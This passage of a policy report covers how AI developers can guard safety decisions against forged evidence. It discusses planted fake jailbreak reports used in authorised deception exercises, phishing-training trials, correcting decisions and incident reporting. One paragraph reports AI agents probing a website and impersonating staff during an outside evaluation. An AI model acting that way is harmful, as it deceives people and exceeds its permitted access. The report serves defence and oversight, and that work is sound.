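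Even so, a stricter written rule for loosening safeguards seems justified, because the people who estimate the 90% may be the people who want the release. The developer could extend its rule on unconfirmed claims about rivals to all evidence for loosening them, and require two sources with separate origins before anyone removes a safeguard. A single plausible report would be enough for a short hold. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues describe, people became less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. Staff could similarly ask whether anyone would have accepted the leaked slide without a second source if it had shown the rival adding identity checks.

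This rule should not apply to restrictions that exist only because of a doubtful report. Otherwise an attacker could forge one alarm, and the developer would need near-certainty to lift the resulting restriction. Each new forgery would add another restriction, and hardly any would ever be lifted. People already find it hard to stop believing a false alarm. In one experiment that Heuer cites, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received made-up scores. They went on believing that they were good or bad at the task even after the researchers explained that the scores were fake.

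When the replication in the example fails, the chance of a real jailbreak drops to 3%. A one-day hold is justified at 1.4% or more, so staff might reasonably spend one more day having a different person repeat the test. Another week is not justified, because that would require a 10% chance. If the second attempt also fails, the developer should lift the hold and return to the safeguards it had before the report arrived.

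## Testing the defences and correcting a deceived decision

A developer can adopt sensible checks and still not know whether staff carry them out when they are busy. It can test this by trying to deceive its own staff, with permission and within limits. Some real deceptions will probably still succeed, so the developer also needs a way to correct decisions that relied on false evidence.

### Planting false evidence

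Suppose the developer in the running example released its model in March and runs an exercise in May, when no release is due. Only four people know about it: the security chief, a lawyer, a board member and a biologist from outside the evaluation team. Over three weeks they send in a fake jailbreak transcript and a PDF of an invented study, and they have an actor phone, posing as an official who wants a safeguard changed. Each fake has a flaw that one of the developer's checks should expose. The study, for instance, describes tests in January on a version of the model that engineers did not finish until February.

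The group agrees on its limits in writing before it starts:

- No real release, restriction or withdrawal may depend on a planted item. A member of the group follows each one and reveals it before anyone acts on it.
- The group never alters real test results. To find out whether staff would notice an edited score, it edits a copy.
- It does not pose as a real official, journalist or colleague without that person's consent. The lawyer approves the script for the call, because pretending to be a US federal official can be a crime.
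- It makes no threats and does not exploit anyone's illness, family or debts.
- It keeps out of the whistleblower channel, where a single discovered fake could put off people with true warnings.
- The exercise ends on a fixed date, and the group then tells everyone involved what it did.

The limits also have to protect people outside the company. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. The evaluators were testing AI systems, not employees, but a planted document can also affect outsiders if someone forwards it to a journalist or a regulator. Each fake should contain a hidden mark that the group can use to prove where it came from.

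### How exercises can backfire

In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, without their agreement, to see whether reviewers would catch the flaws. When more poor-quality changes arrived from the university in April 2021, a senior maintainer suspected another experiment and barred the university from contributing. The researchers said the new changes were honest work. Volunteers then had to re-examine more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions. An employer that authorises an exercise is in a better position, but its staff may still resent the deception and start to suspect honest reports.

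People can also mistake a drill for the real thing. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency played staff a practice message that included the words "this is not a drill", although it also included the word "exercise" several times. An employee sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile, and later reported having believed the message was real. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

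For an AI developer, mistaking a real report for a drill would be worse than mistaking a drill for a real report. If staff expect drills, someone may ignore a true report of a dangerous jailbreak, or an insider may persuade colleagues to ignore it by saying it is only a drill. Staff should therefore treat every report as real. Two people should hold the list of planted items, and one of them should be reachable at any hour. Before a major step, such as withdrawing a model or calling the police, the decision-maker should ask one of them whether the report is on the list. Nobody else should ask, or staff would soon be checking every odd email against the list instead of investigating it.

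A few exercises a year are probably enough. Managers should not punish anyone who is fooled, and the results should go to the board without names.

### Measuring the results

A review team that rejected every report would catch every fake, so the group should also plant true reports. It could take a jailbreak that another team has confirmed but the reviewers have not seen, and send it in from an unfamiliar address. The developer can then calculate three figures.

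| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes caught | Fakes that staff stopped before they could change the decision, divided by all fakes planted | The group plants only crude fakes |
| Share of true reports wrongly rejected | True reports that staff closed as false, divided by all true reports planted | The true reports are unusually clear |
| Time to a sound decision | Hours from a report's arrival to a decision that fits the facts known to the group | An average hides one very slow case or leaves out the wrong decisions |

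The defence has worked if staff mark a forged document as unverified and it has no effect on the decision, even if they don't prove it is forged. The group should still record how long any holding measure lasted.

The developer can also have a second team re-examine a random sample of the real reports that staff closed as false. If three of 60 turn out to be true, about 5% of all the reports closed as false were true. To estimate the share of true reports that staff rejected, the developer also needs to know how many true reports staff accepted.

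A few successful trials give the board little evidence that the defences are excellent. Suppose the group plants five fakes in a year and staff catch all five. A team that caught only 70% of fakes would get the same result about one year in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 17%), and a team that caught 55% would get it about 5% of the time. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, staff would have to catch 59 fakes in a row.

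Comparing two years is no easier. If staff caught three of five fakes last year and all five this year, the improvement could easily be luck. If all ten fakes were equally difficult and staff missed two, both misses would fall in the first year 22% of the time by chance.

A few exercises are still worthwhile because one failure can expose a specific fault. If the fake official succeeds because the contact list has an old number for the agency, the developer can correct the list that day. The developer should use the figures to find such faults, not as a score to show investors.

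### What training can do

Many companies rely on courses that teach employees to recognise deception. The best evidence about these courses concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into clicking a harmful link or entering a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

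The trial covered 19,789 employees, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months of 2023. The centre randomly assigned them to five groups. People in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. Those in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training, which differed in whether it was interactive and whether it discussed the email they had just received.

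On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course and how likely they were to click.

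This is partly because few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other large trials have been similarly discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues' 15-month study of 14,000 employees, found that this kind of training did not help and could backfire. Their later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, but emails that merely warned of consequences worked just as well, so the benefit may have come from the reminder. In a 2025 trial by Andrew Rozema and James Davis with 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, training had no significant effect on how often people clicked on or reported suspicious emails.

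A small improvement for each person matters even less when an attacker needs to fool only one member of a team. If 20 people each have a 10% chance of clicking, and their choices are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will click. Reducing each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that to 82%.

These trials tested quick decisions about email, mostly by distracted people. An evaluator who spends two days on a forged study might do better, or might be easier to fool because the forger has prepared for an expert. No published trial appears to have tested this. For now, a developer should use courses to teach staff the rules and whom to call, but not count them as protection for any piece of evidence. It should put more effort into measures that still work after someone has been fooled, such as security keys, calling back and a second person's approval.

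*Phishing in Organizations* also tested a system in which staff reported suspicious emails, and found that it detected attacks effectively without creating much work. A developer could provide one button or address for reporting any suspicious message, document or call, so that one alert employee can protect colleagues who missed the attack.

The San Diego trial is also a useful model for exercises. The security, legal and research compliance teams approved it. Employees knew that simulations took place but not when, and the centre assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. However, an exercise can easily test the wrong thing. In each of two months of the trial, a mail filter caught nearly all the simulated emails meant for one part of the control group, so the researchers had to discard those results.

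### Repairing a decision

Suppose the developer learns in June that someone at its contractor altered the records of the novice trial, making the model look less helpful than it was. The chief executive relied on that trial when approving the March release. Correcting the decision takes five steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the original records, the messages that came with them and the papers the chief executive read, and record the hash of each file. They also suspend automatic deletion. A developer that keeps users' conversations for only 30 days could otherwise lose the ones that show what the model did.

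2. **List every decision that relied on it.** The map of evidence for the March release is the place to start, but the false result may have spread. Perhaps the safeguards team used it to decide which requests to block, or evaluators used it as the baseline for the next model. Staff should mark the result as withdrawn wherever it appears, so that nobody reuses it as American analysts reused a known fabricator's report before the Iraq war. Staff should also recheck everything else that the suspect handled.

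3. **Retake those decisions without it.** People who did not make the original decision should review the remaining evidence and write down what they would have decided. They may conclude that the release was justified anyway, or that the developer needs a new trial and a holding measure until it is complete. Discovering that a reassuring result was false does not prove that the model is dangerous.

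4. **Tell affected partners and authorities.** These include companies that offer the model to their own customers, outside assessors who read the trial, and any government office that received the result. The developer should tell them what it knows, what it has changed and when it will write again. It can do this before it knows who was responsible.

5. **Correct the public record.** If the developer published the result, it should attach a dated correction to the original page and send it to everyone who received the first announcement. Quietly replacing the page would leave readers relying on old copies. The correction should say whether the decision changed, and should not name a culprit without proof. Hawaii's 38-minute delay is a good reason to prepare a template and decide in advance who can approve it.

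The same steps apply after a false alarm. The developer would lift the restriction, explain the mistake to the users it affected, and tell any real scientist whose name the forger used.

### What developers must report

Developers appear to have no general duty to report a deception campaign, but they may have to report its consequences. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but deception by a person counts only if it results in one of the listed harms, such as an injury caused by tampering with a model's weights. The law also forbids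 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that discovers a false result in its own published report should promptly ask a lawyer how to correct it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. New York's RAISE Act is due to add a 72-hour deadline on January 1, 2027.

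Federal rules are less advanced. President Trump's AI task force discussed standards for reporting safety incidents on November 12 but had not adopted any, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report.

Short reporting deadlines can lead to errors. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be unreliable if the rules assume that a company has already found the cause. A developer can reduce this problem by sending a short report on time that separates confirmed facts from guesses.

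### What developers can share

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have shared safety information through the Frontier Model Forum under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, and the Forum planned to invite other AI companies.

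Working jailbreaks and information about attempts to hack a developer clearly belong in this system. A forged study is harder to place, because it may target the people judging a model rather than the model itself. The Forum could settle this by adding attempts to falsify safety evidence to its list of threats. Members could then share the forged file, the addresses and phone numbers the sender used, and how staff discovered the deception. They would not need to share release plans, and doing so could create problems under competition law.

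The US government has several information-sharing channels, mainly for cyberattacks and software flaws. CISA (2025) published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary partnership to find and fix software vulnerabilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services could exchange such findings (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). A developer could use these channels to report a hacked account that sent false evidence, but they are poorly suited to reporting a fake academic paper.

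Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack and limits their liability for doing so. EconoTimes reported that the act will expire on December 11, 2026. If Congress does not extend it, lawyers may advise companies to share less.

A dedicated centre could bring these channels together. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC, modelled on bodies through which other industries exchange warnings. In February 2026 a CISA official described talks about the centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By November, public discussions of the White House's new AI task force had left CISA out, according to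 Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, support such a centre and want it to connect leading developers with national security agencies. They also propose exercises in which intelligence staff test developers' security. Their main concern is secret tampering with models, but the same teams could also plant false reports as a test, and would probably do it better than a developer's own staff. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. That would be quicker, though their staff might need help recognising a forged capability assessment.

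Whichever channel developers use, each warning should state who first observed the problem and whether anyone has confirmed it. Otherwise, companies that pass on another company's false warning could appear to be confirming it.
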